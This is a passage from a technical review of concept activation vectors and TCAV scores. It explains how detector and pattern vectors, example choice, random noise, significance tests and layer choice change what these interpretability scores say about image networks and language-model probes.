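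$$\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_-}{n_+ + n_-}\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The fraction changes only the vector's length, so the difference of means, PatternCAV and FastCAV are the same vector once scaled to length 1, and they give the same TCAV score.

Ridge regression without a penalty, also called ordinary least squares, shows how a detector differs from a pattern. Its vector points along

$$v \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

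where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. This improves detection but turns the vector away from the pattern, unless the variation is the same in every direction.

### How a good detector reverses the score

Suppose a layer stores a concept $s$ and an unrelated nuisance $d$, such as the brightness of the photograph, in two numbers:

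$$a = s\,(1,0) + d\,(1,1) = (s+d,\ d).$$

The best detector is $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second number from the first leaves exactly $s$. But raising $s$ moves the activation along $(1,0)$. If the nuisance is equally common in both groups of examples, the difference of means also points along $(1,0)$.

Now let the class logit have the gradient $(1,2)$. The logit is then $(s+d) + 2d = s + 3d$, so raising $s$ by 1 raises it by 1. Before scaling to length 1, the two sensitivities are

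$$(1,2)\cdot(1,-1) = -1, \qquad (1,2)\cdot(1,0) = 1.$$

These values hold for every input, so the concept's TCAV score is 0 with the detector and 1 with the pattern. The correct score is 1. The detector gives the wrong score because a step along it also changes the nuisance $d$. The step $(1,-1)$ equals $2\,(1,0) - (1,1)$, so it raises $s$ by 2 and lowers $d$ by 1, which changes the logit by $2 - 3 = -1$.

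Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for brain imaging. A classifier can put a large weight on a measurement that carries no signal if that measurement helps cancel noise in another one. The weight is useful for prediction but gives little information about where the signal is.

How far the detector turns depends on the other noise in the layer. Pahde and colleagues work this out for a concept that moves activations along $(1,0)$, a nuisance with variance 1 along $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$, and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the two numbers. Among vectors of the form $(1, w_2)$, the activations in each group vary least along the one with

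$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}.$$

They prove that less variation within the groups gives logistic regression a better expected fit, so the probe learns this vector instead of the true direction $(1,0)$. At an angle $\tau$ of 45°, the formula becomes $-0.5/(\sigma^2+0.5)$. The detector is again $(1,-1)$ without other noise, $(1,-0.5)$ with a noise variance of 0.5, and $(1,-0.1)$ with a variance of 4.5. For a network with the gradient $(1,2)$, the sensitivities in these three cases are −1, 0 and 0.8. The TCAV score therefore rises from 0 to 1 as noise increases, although the network uses the concept in the same way throughout.

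The scale of the activations can have the same effect. Multiplying one entry of every activation by 10 makes the pattern's entry ten times larger, but logistic regression without a penalty gives the detector a weight ten times smaller. Suppose the detector and the pattern are both $(1,1)$ at first and the gradient is $(2,-1)$, so both sensitivities are 1. If we multiply the first entry by 10 and divide the network's next weight on it by 10, the network's output stays the same for every input. But the gradient becomes $(0.2,-1)$ and the detector becomes $(0.1,1)$, so the detector's sensitivity falls to −0.98. The pattern becomes $(10,1)$, and its sensitivity is still 1. Rescaling the entries before training the probe can reduce this problem, but Pahde and colleagues report that people often neglect this step.

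### Measuring vectors against the true direction

To find out whether this happens in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues prepared three image datasets in which they controlled a concept.

- They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a skin cancer dataset.
- They brightened 20% of the images in one age group of a dataset of hand X-rays.
- They generated a version of FunnyBirds with ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All the other parts were random, so a network had to use the defining part.

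The true direction for each image is the difference between the network's activations on a copy with the concept and a copy without it. The cosine similarity between the CAV and each true direction was then averaged over the images.

In VGG16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers, the pattern vector was significantly closer to the true direction than the SVM vector at every layer and on all three datasets. The SVM vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations brought the detectors closer to the true direction, but the pattern vector was still closer.

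This test favours the pattern by design, because the difference of means estimates the average true direction when the concept is unrelated to everything else in the images. The result still shows that trained networks have enough nuisance variation to make the detector miss that direction.

The FunnyBirds networks also allow a test of TCAV scores, because each class depends on a known part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the score for that part was from the neutral value of 0.5. With the pattern vector, the distance was 0.5, the largest possible, on both VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. With SVM, logistic, ridge and lasso vectors (lasso is a variant of ridge that sets many weights to zero), the distance was smaller on both networks. On VGG16, the SVM vector responded to the wing in the right place, but in some images noise elsewhere in the grid outweighed that response and made the total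 sensitivity negative. Most of the detectors were more than 90% accurate on new images, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

The distance from 0.5 is a lenient measure because a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1, even though 0 would suggest that the defining part is evidence against its class. On a third network, ResNet18, every fitting method reached the maximum distance. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the network spreading its response to a concept over the whole image. A simpler explanation is that only averaging and a linear step normally follow ResNet18's last block, so any single vector, even a random one, would score 0 or 1.

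### Removing a shortcut along the vector

A stricter test is to change a network using the vector and see whether its behaviour changes as intended. Pahde and colleagues took the networks that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma and trained them further with an extra penalty,

$$\big(\nabla h(a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

which discourages the output from responding to steps along $v$. If $v$ represents the timestamp, the network should stop relying on it and do better on test images that all have a timestamp. The table gives the accuracy on those images.

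| Network | No correction | SVM | Logistic regression | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 61% | 72% | 73% |

The pattern vector does best on all four networks, but its lead is large only on VGG16; logistic regression comes within five points of it on the other three. The size of the lead also depends on the setup. In an earlier version of *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) corrected EfficientNet-B0 for the brightness cue in the X-rays. The corrected network's accuracy on brightened images was 61% with the pattern vector and at most 50% with a detector. In the 2025 version, the SVM, logistic and pattern vectors all reach 75%.

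Pahde and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for the uncorrected networks, using each image's own true direction in place of a fitted vector. On ResNet50, adding the timestamp lowered accuracy from 85% to 51%, but the TCAV score for the timestamp was only 0.04 from neutral. On VGG16, accuracy fell from 82% to 28%, and the score was 0.14 from neutral. These scores had no fitting error, so a better vector could not have corrected them. The likely cause is that TCAV counts the signs of slopes, which describe the effect of small changes, while adding a timestamp is a large change.

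### When the choice of fit makes little difference

Schmalwasser and colleagues report much smaller differences between fitting methods. They designed FastCAV to save time, because a layer of a large network can have over a million entries and the significance test requires many vectors. FastCAV was 46 times faster than an SVM on average. They prove that FastCAV finds the same direction as the least-squares detector if the activations in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction. SVMs also come close to that detector when the layer has far more entries than there are examples.

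In seven image networks, the average cosine similarity between FastCAV and SVM vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90. The two were about equally accurate as probes, and FastCAV varied less when the researchers changed the random images. On GoogLeNet, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged" for the class "ladybug".

A cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26 to 36 degrees. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, two vectors this far apart would give sensitivities of opposite sign for 14 to 20% of inputs. This could move the score across 0.5 for a concept with a weak influence, but would hardly matter for one with a strong influence.

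The ladybug comparison also can't show which method is more accurate, because nobody knows how much GoogLeNet relies on stripes to recognise ladybugs. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest that the network responds to blades of grass in the photographs. If so, both vectors could lead to the same wrong conclusion about stripes on the insect.

### Probes that decode well and steer badly

Concepts such as a probability or a year of birth have many possible values, so analysts use regression instead of classification. Emneby and colleagues compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression on their small transformer, whose correct output is known for every belief state. They fitted both probes to the belief state on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighting each sequence by its probability, so the data contained no sampling error.

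To steer the network, they applied the smallest shift in activation that would change the probe's output by the chosen amount. They compared the results with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns directions from trial interventions, without decoding. They ran a similar comparison on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. There, they steered by copying the component along the vector from one person's activation to another's. All errors in the table are mean squared errors, and the steering errors for the two models are on different scales.

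| Model | Fit | Decoding error | Steering error | Variance along the vector | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
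| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, least squares gives the best direction for decoding but the worst for steering. On Llama-2-7B, its steering error is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge regression and DAS both roughly halve this error. DAS trains its direction for steering but does only slightly better than ridge regression, so most of the remaining error is not specific to ridge regression.

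Emneby and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the activations into principal components, perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently of each other. The weight that a regression gives to one of these directions is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. For example, suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 1, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the vector points almost entirely along the direction that barely varies. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights are about 0.24 and 0.01, and the order is reversed.

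A direction that the network doesn't use can still have a small covariance with the target, either by chance or because it carries leftover information. Least squares divides this covariance by the direction's variance, so if the variance is tiny, the weight can be large. A tiny shift along that direction then changes the probe's output but hardly affects the network. In the small transformer, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ made up 91.5% of the squared weights. Variation that small may be mostly rounding error, in which case even a slight penalty or dropping nearly constant directions would remove its effect on the fit.

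Testing the probe on new examples does not reliably reveal the problem. It did on Llama-2-7B, where the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge error barely changed. In the small transformer, however, least squares decoded new sequences about ten times as accurately as ridge regression, yet steering with the least-squares vector had almost no effect.

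Emneby and colleagues do not compute TCAV scores, but the same vectors could make those scores misleading too. A TCAV score doesn't depend on how far real activations move along a CAV, so it can be high for a direction in which they never move. But most CAVs come from classifiers rather than regressions, and it is still unclear whether the argument applies to logistic probes.

### Choosing the penalty

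The ridge penalty $\lambda$ determines where the concept vector falls between a detector and a pattern. With no penalty, ridge regression gives the least-squares detector. As $\lambda$ grows, the variance in the formula matters less, until each weight is proportional to the covariance alone, which defines the pattern vector.

Steering in both models improved up to a certain penalty and then got worse, which suggests that patterns are not always best. In the small transformer, however, the decline may come from the size of the shift rather than its direction, since the angle to DAS did not increase again. A large penalty shrinks the probe's weights, so it takes a larger shift to change the probe's reading, and that shift overshoots.

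On Llama-2-7B, the vector itself turned away from the DAS direction, possibly by chance. One direction in the layer has a variance of 25,570, so with 8,000 examples its covariance with birth year would typically be about 1.8 even if the two were unrelated. The real covariance along the best ridge vector is at most about 2. A pattern vector can therefore pick up a lot of noise from high-variance directions, while least squares picks it up from low-variance ones.

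Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty whose concept vector steers the model best. Finding it requires interventions with a known correct result, which an analyst explaining a melanoma classifier does not have. The researchers also chose the penalty and reported the steering error on the same data, which makes ridge regression look better than it would on new data. The difference is probably small because they chose from only about a dozen penalties.

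### Nuisances and correlated concepts

Pattern vectors exclude a nuisance feature only if it is equally common in both groups of examples. Otherwise they include it, as the vector for red included "triangle". Detectors can avoid this error, but they have a different one when the network stores the concept and the nuisance feature along overlapping directions.

The table compares the two for a network with the gradient $(0,1)$. The concept always moves the activation along $(1,0)$, so the correct sensitivity is 0. The nuisance moves it along either $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to the concept's direction, or $(1,1)$, which overlaps with it. In the correlated cases, the nuisance averages 0.5 higher in the concept examples. The detector is the least-squares vector for data with no other noise.

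| Nuisance direction | Nuisance in the examples | Detector | Its sensitivity | Pattern | Its sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | Balanced | $(1,0)$ | 0 | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| Perpendicular | Correlated | $(1,0)$ | 0 | $(1,\,0.5)$ | 0.5 |
| Overlapping | Balanced | $(1,-1)$ | −1 | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| Overlapping | Correlated | $(1,-1)$ | −1 | $(1.5,\,0.5)$ | 0.5 |

The pattern vector, fitted on balanced examples, is the better default for TCAV. It is correct whenever the examples are balanced, which an analyst can often arrange. The detector vector is correct whenever the concept directions are perpendicular, but the analyst has no control over how the network stores its concepts. If the analyst can't separate the concepts in the examples, neither vector is reliable.

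Some recent methods already use the difference of means. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) computes it from image segments that show a concept, such as a beak, and segments that show other concepts. Using segments instead of whole photographs keeps much of the background out of the vector.

Detectors remain the better choice for deciding whether an image contains a concept. Pahde and colleagues recommend them for networks that first predict a set of concepts and then classify the image from those predictions. An analyst can also fit both kinds of vector to the same examples and compute a TCAV score with each. Both scores could be wrong even if they agree, but if they disagree, at least one of the vectors reflects something besides the concept, and editing the inputs can show which score is closer to the network's behaviour.

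## How much do the choice of examples and chance change the score?

Even with a fixed fitting method, the vector's direction depends on the examples. The analyst chooses the concept images and the kind of images to contrast them with, and these choices can change what the vector means. The analyst usually draws the individual negative examples at random, which adds noise to the direction.

### What the examples contrast

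*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* summarises work by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that vectors for the same concept can have low cosine similarity if they come from different concept datasets. The explanation of a network can therefore change even when the network stays the same. Low similarity alone is not enough to predict which scores would change, because the scores also depend on the network's gradients.

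Several sets of images can reasonably represent one concept. For "red", Pfau and colleagues mention plain colour patches and the 100 reddest test images. If the reddest images mostly show strawberries and fire engines, the vector also represents those objects. To avoid this, they advise taking the same number of images from each class for every colour. Among the remaining candidates, they prefer the set for which the scores of meaningless vectors vary least. This makes a real effect easier to detect, but it doesn't show that the set represents red.

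The choice of negative examples matters as much. For their melanoma classifier, Nicolson and colleagues used 12 medical concepts labelled by experts, with 70 images per concept. They also labelled three possible confounders (dark corners, dark borders and rulers). For the medical concepts, probes were more accurate when the negative examples were images labelled "absent" than when they were random. Even so, their accuracy was at most 75%, compared with 80 to 90% for the confounders.

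Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the confounders are easier because they are visually simple. The network may also encode the medical concepts only weakly, or 70 images may be too few to find them. The higher accuracy for rulers doesn't mean that the classifier relies on them.

The choice of negative examples also changes what the score measures. The experts labelled each medical concept as regular, irregular or absent. Suppose a layer stores two numbers for each lesion, one for whether it has streaks and one for whether they are irregular. Lesions without streaks are at $(0,0)$, those with regular streaks at $(1,0)$ and those with irregular streaks at $(1,1)$. The melanoma logit has the gradient $(-1.2,\,1)$, so streaks lower it by 1.2 and irregularity raises it by 1. In the random images, 60% of lesions have no streaks, 20% have regular ones and 20% have irregular ones.

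| Negative examples for "irregular streaks" | Difference of means | Sensitivity before scaling | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No streaks | $(1,\,1)$ | −0.2 | 0 |
| Random images | $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | 0.08 | 1 |
| Regular streaks | $(0,\,1)$ | 1 | 1 |

The first score is correct if the question is whether irregular streaks favour melanoma more than no streaks do, and the last is correct if the question is whether irregularity favours melanoma in a lesion that already has streaks. The score with random images depends on how common streaks are in the collection. If 80% of the random lesions had no streaks and 10% had each kind of streak, the difference of means would be $(0.8,\,0.9)$, the sensitivity would be −0.06 and the score would be 0.

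The same constructed example suggests why Nicolson and colleagues found a slightly positive similarity between the vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels. Both vectors came from a contrast with "absent", so both should partly encode that vessels are present. In the example, the vectors for regular and irregular streaks are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with a similarity of 0.71, even though the layer stores presence and irregularity separately. Contrasting regular and irregular streaks directly with each other would give opposite vectors.

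### Generated images instead of photographs

Image generators can reduce the time it takes to collect concept images. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared generated images with real ones for 41 concepts, such as "striped" and "cast iron". Three generators each made 200 images per concept from a fixed prompt. The researchers then computed vectors from the generated and the real images in the last two convolutional layers of four image classifiers.

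The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator, or an angle of 54 to 57 degrees. The similarity varied widely between concepts: it was 0.71 to 0.87 for "honeycombed" but at most 0.31 for "cast iron".

The generated images also varied less than the real ones. Two separate batches of generated images gave more similar vectors than two equally large batches of real images. A vector can therefore be very stable because its examples are alike, and still point in a different direction from the vector from real images.

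Astolfi and colleagues used Visual-TCAV, which measures the size of a concept's contribution, to compare explanations based on generated and real images. The scores differed by about 0.04 on average. When the researchers edited the concept out of the class images, the score fell by an average of 0.031 with vectors from real images, but only by 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated ones. With vectors from real images, larger falls in the score tended to accompany larger falls in the probability of the class (rank correlation 0.66).

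This favours the real images somewhat, because their scores responded more to the removal of the concept. But nobody knows how much these classifiers rely on cast iron, and the real images may contain more background than the generated ones. The texture prompt specified close-ups dominated by the concept, which could make the generated images' concept vectors cleaner in some cases. The results also don't show how much ordinary TCAV scores would change, because those scores depend only on the signs of the directional derivatives.

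### More data steadies the vector, but not always its sign

The random draw of negative examples adds noise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* gives the example of an analyst who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. It analyses how this noise depends on the number of random examples, $N$, when the concept examples stay the same. It measures a vector's variability by summing the variances of its entries.

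For logistic regression, the researchers prove that this total variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, so using ten times as many random examples cuts it to a tenth. The proof assumes, among other things, that the random examples surround the average concept example on all sides and that the fitted vector settles on a limit. They obtain similar results for support vector machines and the difference of means. In experiments with $N$ from 10 to 300, the variance fell roughly as predicted for networks that process images, tables, text, or images combined with text.

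The conceptual sensitivity of a single input becomes steadier at the same rate, because it is the vector multiplied by a fixed gradient. But in most of the experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same as $N$ grew. The researchers attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can reverse its sign.

Suppose the measured sensitivity of one input follows a normal distribution around its true value $\mu$, with a variance of $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that it is positive is

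$$P(S_N > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, this gives:

| $N$ | Standard deviation of the sensitivity | Chance of a positive sign if $\mu = 0$ | Chance of a positive sign if $\mu = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

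The true sensitivity is zero when the network encodes a concept but doesn't use it, because an accurate vector for the concept is at a right angle to the gradient. Noise in the fitted vector then determines the sign of the measured sensitivity, so the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative however many examples the analyst adds.

The effect on the score for a whole class depends on whether the signs change together. For two inputs with a true sensitivity of zero, let $\rho$ be the correlation between their measured sensitivities across different vectors. The covariance between their yes-or-no counts is then

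$$\frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi},$$

which doesn't contain $N$. If every input has the same gradient, $\rho$ is 1, all the signs change together, and the score jumps between 0 and 1. If the gradients are unrelated, most changes cancel and the score stays near 0.5. With many inputs and a correlation of 0.5, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so scores of 0.2 and 0.8 would both be unremarkable for an unused concept.

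A flat variance between 10 and 300 examples does not prove that the true sensitivities are zero. With $\mu = 0.01$, the chance of a positive sign is only 0.57 at $N = 300$, so a weak influence would look much the same as none. In Schnoor and colleagues' experiments on bird photographs, the variance of the ordinary TCAV score did fall as the number of examples rose from 40 to 400.

More data can also make a wrong score more stable. If the red examples are mostly triangles, the score for red approaches 1 as more data removes the noise, even though the network uses only shape.

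Random images are usually plentiful, while concept examples are scarce. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* puts the average at about 50 images per concept in Broden, a widely used collection. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the vector as

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-},$$

where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ describe the spread of the concept and negative examples, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are their numbers. If both groups have the same spread, 50 examples of each give a factor of 0.04. Raising the number of negative examples to 5,000 lowers it only to about 0.02. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the particular 50 concept images, and repeated runs with those same images can't reveal it.

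### A smooth score in place of the sign

The smoothed α-TCAV score, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, reduces the jumps that sign changes cause. Schnoor and colleagues propose two values of $\alpha$, which they compare with the usual practice of averaging scores over several vectors. If an analyst has $N$ examples and divides them among $s$ vectors, the two values are

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}, \qquad \alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}.$$

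With $\alpha^*$, a single vector fitted on all the examples gives the same expected score as the average over $s$ vectors. With $\alpha^\dagger$, the score for an input is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given its measured sensitivity and a flat prior.

The normal model above allows a direct comparison for one input. The table assumes 400 examples and $\sigma = 1$. Where the analyst splits the examples, it assumes ten vectors fitted on 40 examples each.

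| Method | Unused concept ($\mu = 0$): mean | Standard deviation | Weak influence ($\mu = 0.1$): mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, one vector | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Sign, average over ten vectors | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Smooth score with $\alpha^*$ | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Smooth score with $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Splitting the examples makes each vector noisier, which pulls the expected score for a weak influence from 0.98 towards 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues make this their main argument against dividing a fixed set of examples. They prove that the $\alpha^*$ score never has a larger variance than the average over several vectors. The result also holds for the score of a whole class if the vectors are normally distributed and their covariance is known.

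*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* gives the opposite advice. For stable scores, it recommends averaging several runs with a moderate number of random examples each, because the variance of the average falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs. It recommends one large set only when the vector itself must be stable, for example to steer a network. The two papers agree about the variance, and their disagreement matters mainly when examples are scarce. An analyst with plenty of random images can add runs without using fewer images in each. Dividing 50 concept images among ten vectors would do more harm, but the original TCAV procedure avoids this by reusing all the concept images in every run.

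The score for an unused concept does not converge with more data under either setting of $\alpha$, because both values grow with $\sqrt{N}$ and exactly offset the shrinking noise in the sensitivity. With $\alpha^\dagger$, the score for a single input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever $N$ is. A fixed $\alpha$ would make the score converge to 0.5, but the score would then depend on the scale of the activations and the output.

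The $\alpha^\dagger$ score also measures how certain the sign of a concept's influence is, not how strong the influence is. In a linear model with the logit $5a + 0.01b$, a fixed $\alpha$ of 1 gave clearly different scores for $a$ and $b$, but with $\alpha^\dagger$ and enough examples, both scores would approach 1.

To score a class, Schnoor and colleagues divide each input's sensitivity $S_i$ by its own standard deviation $\tau_i$, which they calculate from the input's gradient and the covariance of the vector. For $m$ inputs, the score is

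$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 for the probability version and $1/\sqrt{s-1}$ for the version that matches the average over $s$ vectors. An input with a gradient of zero counts as one half.

They tested the scores on a network that classifies bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn sets of examples for each setting. The $\alpha^*$ score closely matched the average over five vectors and had a lower variance, while the ordinary score from one vector varied most. $\alpha^*$ ranked the concepts almost exactly as the average over five vectors did, and $\alpha^\dagger$ ranked them almost exactly as the ordinary score did.

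The researchers also checked each score against the sign of the sensitivity along a reference vector fitted on a large separate set of images. The pooled reference compared all images with an attribute to all images without it. The balanced reference made this comparison within each species and then averaged the differences, so that the vector for an attribute common in one species would not simply represent that species. The $\alpha^\dagger$ score did especially well when judged by the pooled reference, but $\alpha^*$ was generally more reliable when judged by the balanced one.

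The share of positive sensitivities often differed considerably between the two references. For some of the smooth scores, the error against the balanced reference rose slightly with more data, because there was less noise to mask the difference in direction. Smoothing can reduce the noise from a random draw, but it can't correct a vector that mixes an attribute with a species. The experiment also has no known decision rule, since both references are themselves concept vectors.

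### Which concepts pass a significance test

The original TCAV procedure uses a t-test to rule out meaningless concepts. Pfau and colleagues checked how often irrelevant concepts pass this test, using textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for the class "apron" at five layers of GoogLeNet. Every texture and colour passed at every layer, both before and after correcting for the number of tests.

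They explain that the scores of meaningless vectors are not normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates how much these scores vary. Reusing the concept images probably makes this worse. Suppose 500 runs with the same concept images give an average score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the average is about 0.0045, so the difference from 0.5 is highly significant in the t-test. But if meaningless vectors give scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 around 0.5, about 62% of those scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's average. The t-test shows that this set of images reliably gives a score above 0.5, but an arbitrary set of images might do the same.

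Welch's t-test against random vectors doesn't fully solve the problem, because it also compares averages.

A permutation test compares the concept's score with the whole range of scores that meaningless labels produce. The analyst keeps the images but shuffles the labels that mark which of them show the concept, trains a probe on the shuffled labels, and computes a score. After many repetitions, the p-value is

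$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffled scores at least as far from 0.5 as the real score}}{\text{number of shuffles}}.$$

In the example above, $p$ would be about 0.62. Pfau and colleagues used 500 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05. With their fixed-step method, RCAV, 13% of the texture tests and 5% of the colour tests passed before correction for multiple tests, and none passed after.

RCAV differs from TCAV in both the score and the significance test, so the researchers also combined each score with each test. The table gives the share of texture tests for "great white shark" that passed, without the correction.

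| Significance test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with randomly drawn vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The t-test is the larger problem, because RCAV also passes almost everything when it uses one. But TCAV still passes 60% with a permutation test, so changing the test alone does not fix it. The experiment is small. The percentages are consistent with 15 tests (three textures at five layers), in which case 60% would be nine tests and 13% would be two.

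Pfau and colleagues chose these pairs because a connection seemed unlikely, and they say they don't know the true answer. GoogLeNet might respond to the texture of water when it recognises sharks, or to colours common in photographs of aprons, so some of the apparent false positives could be correct. An untrained network would have a known answer, but the researchers note that its probes are often less accurate, so the result might not apply to trained networks.

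A stricter test can also miss concepts that matter. When the permutation test is applied to the TCAV score, it can't detect any concept in layers near the output where every individual vector scores exactly 0 or 1. Every shuffled score in those layers is as far from 0.5 as the real one, so the p-value is 1 for every concept, including one that the network requires. Pfau and colleagues still found significant concepts with RCAV when they repeated two of the original TCAV experiments, though again there was no known rule to compare them with.

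A concept can pass the permutation test even if the network doesn't use it. If all the red examples are triangles, shuffling the labels removes the information about shape as well as colour, so "red" can pass easily in a network that uses only shape.

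## How does the choice of layer change the score?

TCAV computes each score at a single layer, so the same concept and class can have a separate score for each layer of the network. These scores sometimes contradict each other.

### One concept at two layers

A concept's score can differ between layers because each layer has its own probe, which may be more or less accurate, and its own way of encoding the concept. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that match the vector for "car" at successive layers of an image network. The images for earlier layers contained box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car, while those for later layers contained whole sections of cars. The gradient also differs between layers, because less computation remains between a later layer and the output.

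Suppose the network turns an activation $a$ at an earlier layer into $f(a)$ at a later one, and $h$ is the rest of the network up to the class logit. With the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the two layers, the sensitivities are

$$S_1 = \nabla h\big(f(a)\big)\cdot J(a)\,v_1, \qquad S_2 = \nabla h\big(f(a)\big)\cdot v_2 ,$$

where the matrix $J(a)$ contains the rates at which the later activation changes with the earlier one. Both formulas contain the same gradient. The scores can differ only because $v_2$ is not the shift that a small step along $v_1$ causes at the later layer.

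If someone adds faint stripes to a photograph, the change passes through every layer, and its effect on the logit is the same whichever layer the tester looks at. Concept vectors that represented this small change accurately at two layers would therefore give the same sensitivity. If the two layers give contradictory scores, at least one of the vectors doesn't represent the change accurately, but matching scores don't show that either vector does.

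A made-up network that looks for squares shows how a score can reverse. Its earlier layer stores two numbers for each shape: $c$ for right-angled corners and $g$ for arms that cross in the middle. The later layer turns them into a square signal $q$ and a cross signal $k$:

$$q = \max(0,\ c-0.5g), \qquad k = 2\max(0,\ c+g-1.5), \qquad \text{logit} = q-k .$$

| Shape | Earlier layer $(c,g)$ | Later layer $(q,k)$ | Logit for "square" |
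|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Cross | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 |

If the analyst contrasts crosses with circles, the difference of means is $(1,1)$ at the earlier layer and $(0.5,1)$ at the later one. For a square, the gradients at the two layers are $(1,-0.5)$ and $(1,-1)$, so the sensitivities are 0.5 and −0.5. "Cross" therefore scores 1 at the earlier layer and 0 at the later one, although both layers separate crosses from circles perfectly.

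The later layer's score describes this network better, because crosses get the lowest logit. At the earlier layer, a small step towards "cross" adds corners, which squares also have, but is too short to activate the cross signal. A full step would lower the logit from 1 to −1.5. Contrasting crosses with squares instead of circles would give negative sensitivities at both layers.

### When two vectors have the same effect

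Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if a step along either one has the same effect on the network, whatever the input:

$$f(a+v_1) = f(a)+v_2 \quad \text{for every } a .$$

They prove that, if $f$ is differentiable, such vectors exist only if it has the form

$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b, \qquad g(a+v_1)=g(a),$$

where $M$ is a nonzero matrix, $b$ is a constant and $g$ repeats itself after every step of $v_1$. The proof starts from the fact that $v_2$ is the same for every $a$. Differentiating both sides therefore gives $f'(a+v_1)=f'(a)$, so the slope of $f$ repeats after each step. A function with a repeating slope is the sum of a repeating part and a linear part. Without the linear part, $v_2$ would be zero and could not represent a concept.

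A linear map with matrix $M$ meets the condition, with $v_2 = Mv_1$, but the nonlinear steps in a network usually don't. The ReLU, a common nonlinear step, replaces negative numbers with zero. Raising its input by 1 raises its output by 1 if the input starts at 2, by 0.5 if it starts at −0.5, and not at all if it starts at −3. In the made-up network, adding $(1,1)$ to the earlier activation changes a circle's later activation by $(0.5,1)$ but a square's by $(0.5,3)$, so no single $v_2$ works for both.

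Nicolson and colleagues don't rule out that a trained network could contain a suitable periodic function, but they think its period is unlikely to match a CAV. The theorem also covers every possible activation, while real inputs produce only some of them. If a step doesn't switch any ReLU on or off for those inputs, the map between the layers is linear along that step, and consistent vectors can exist.

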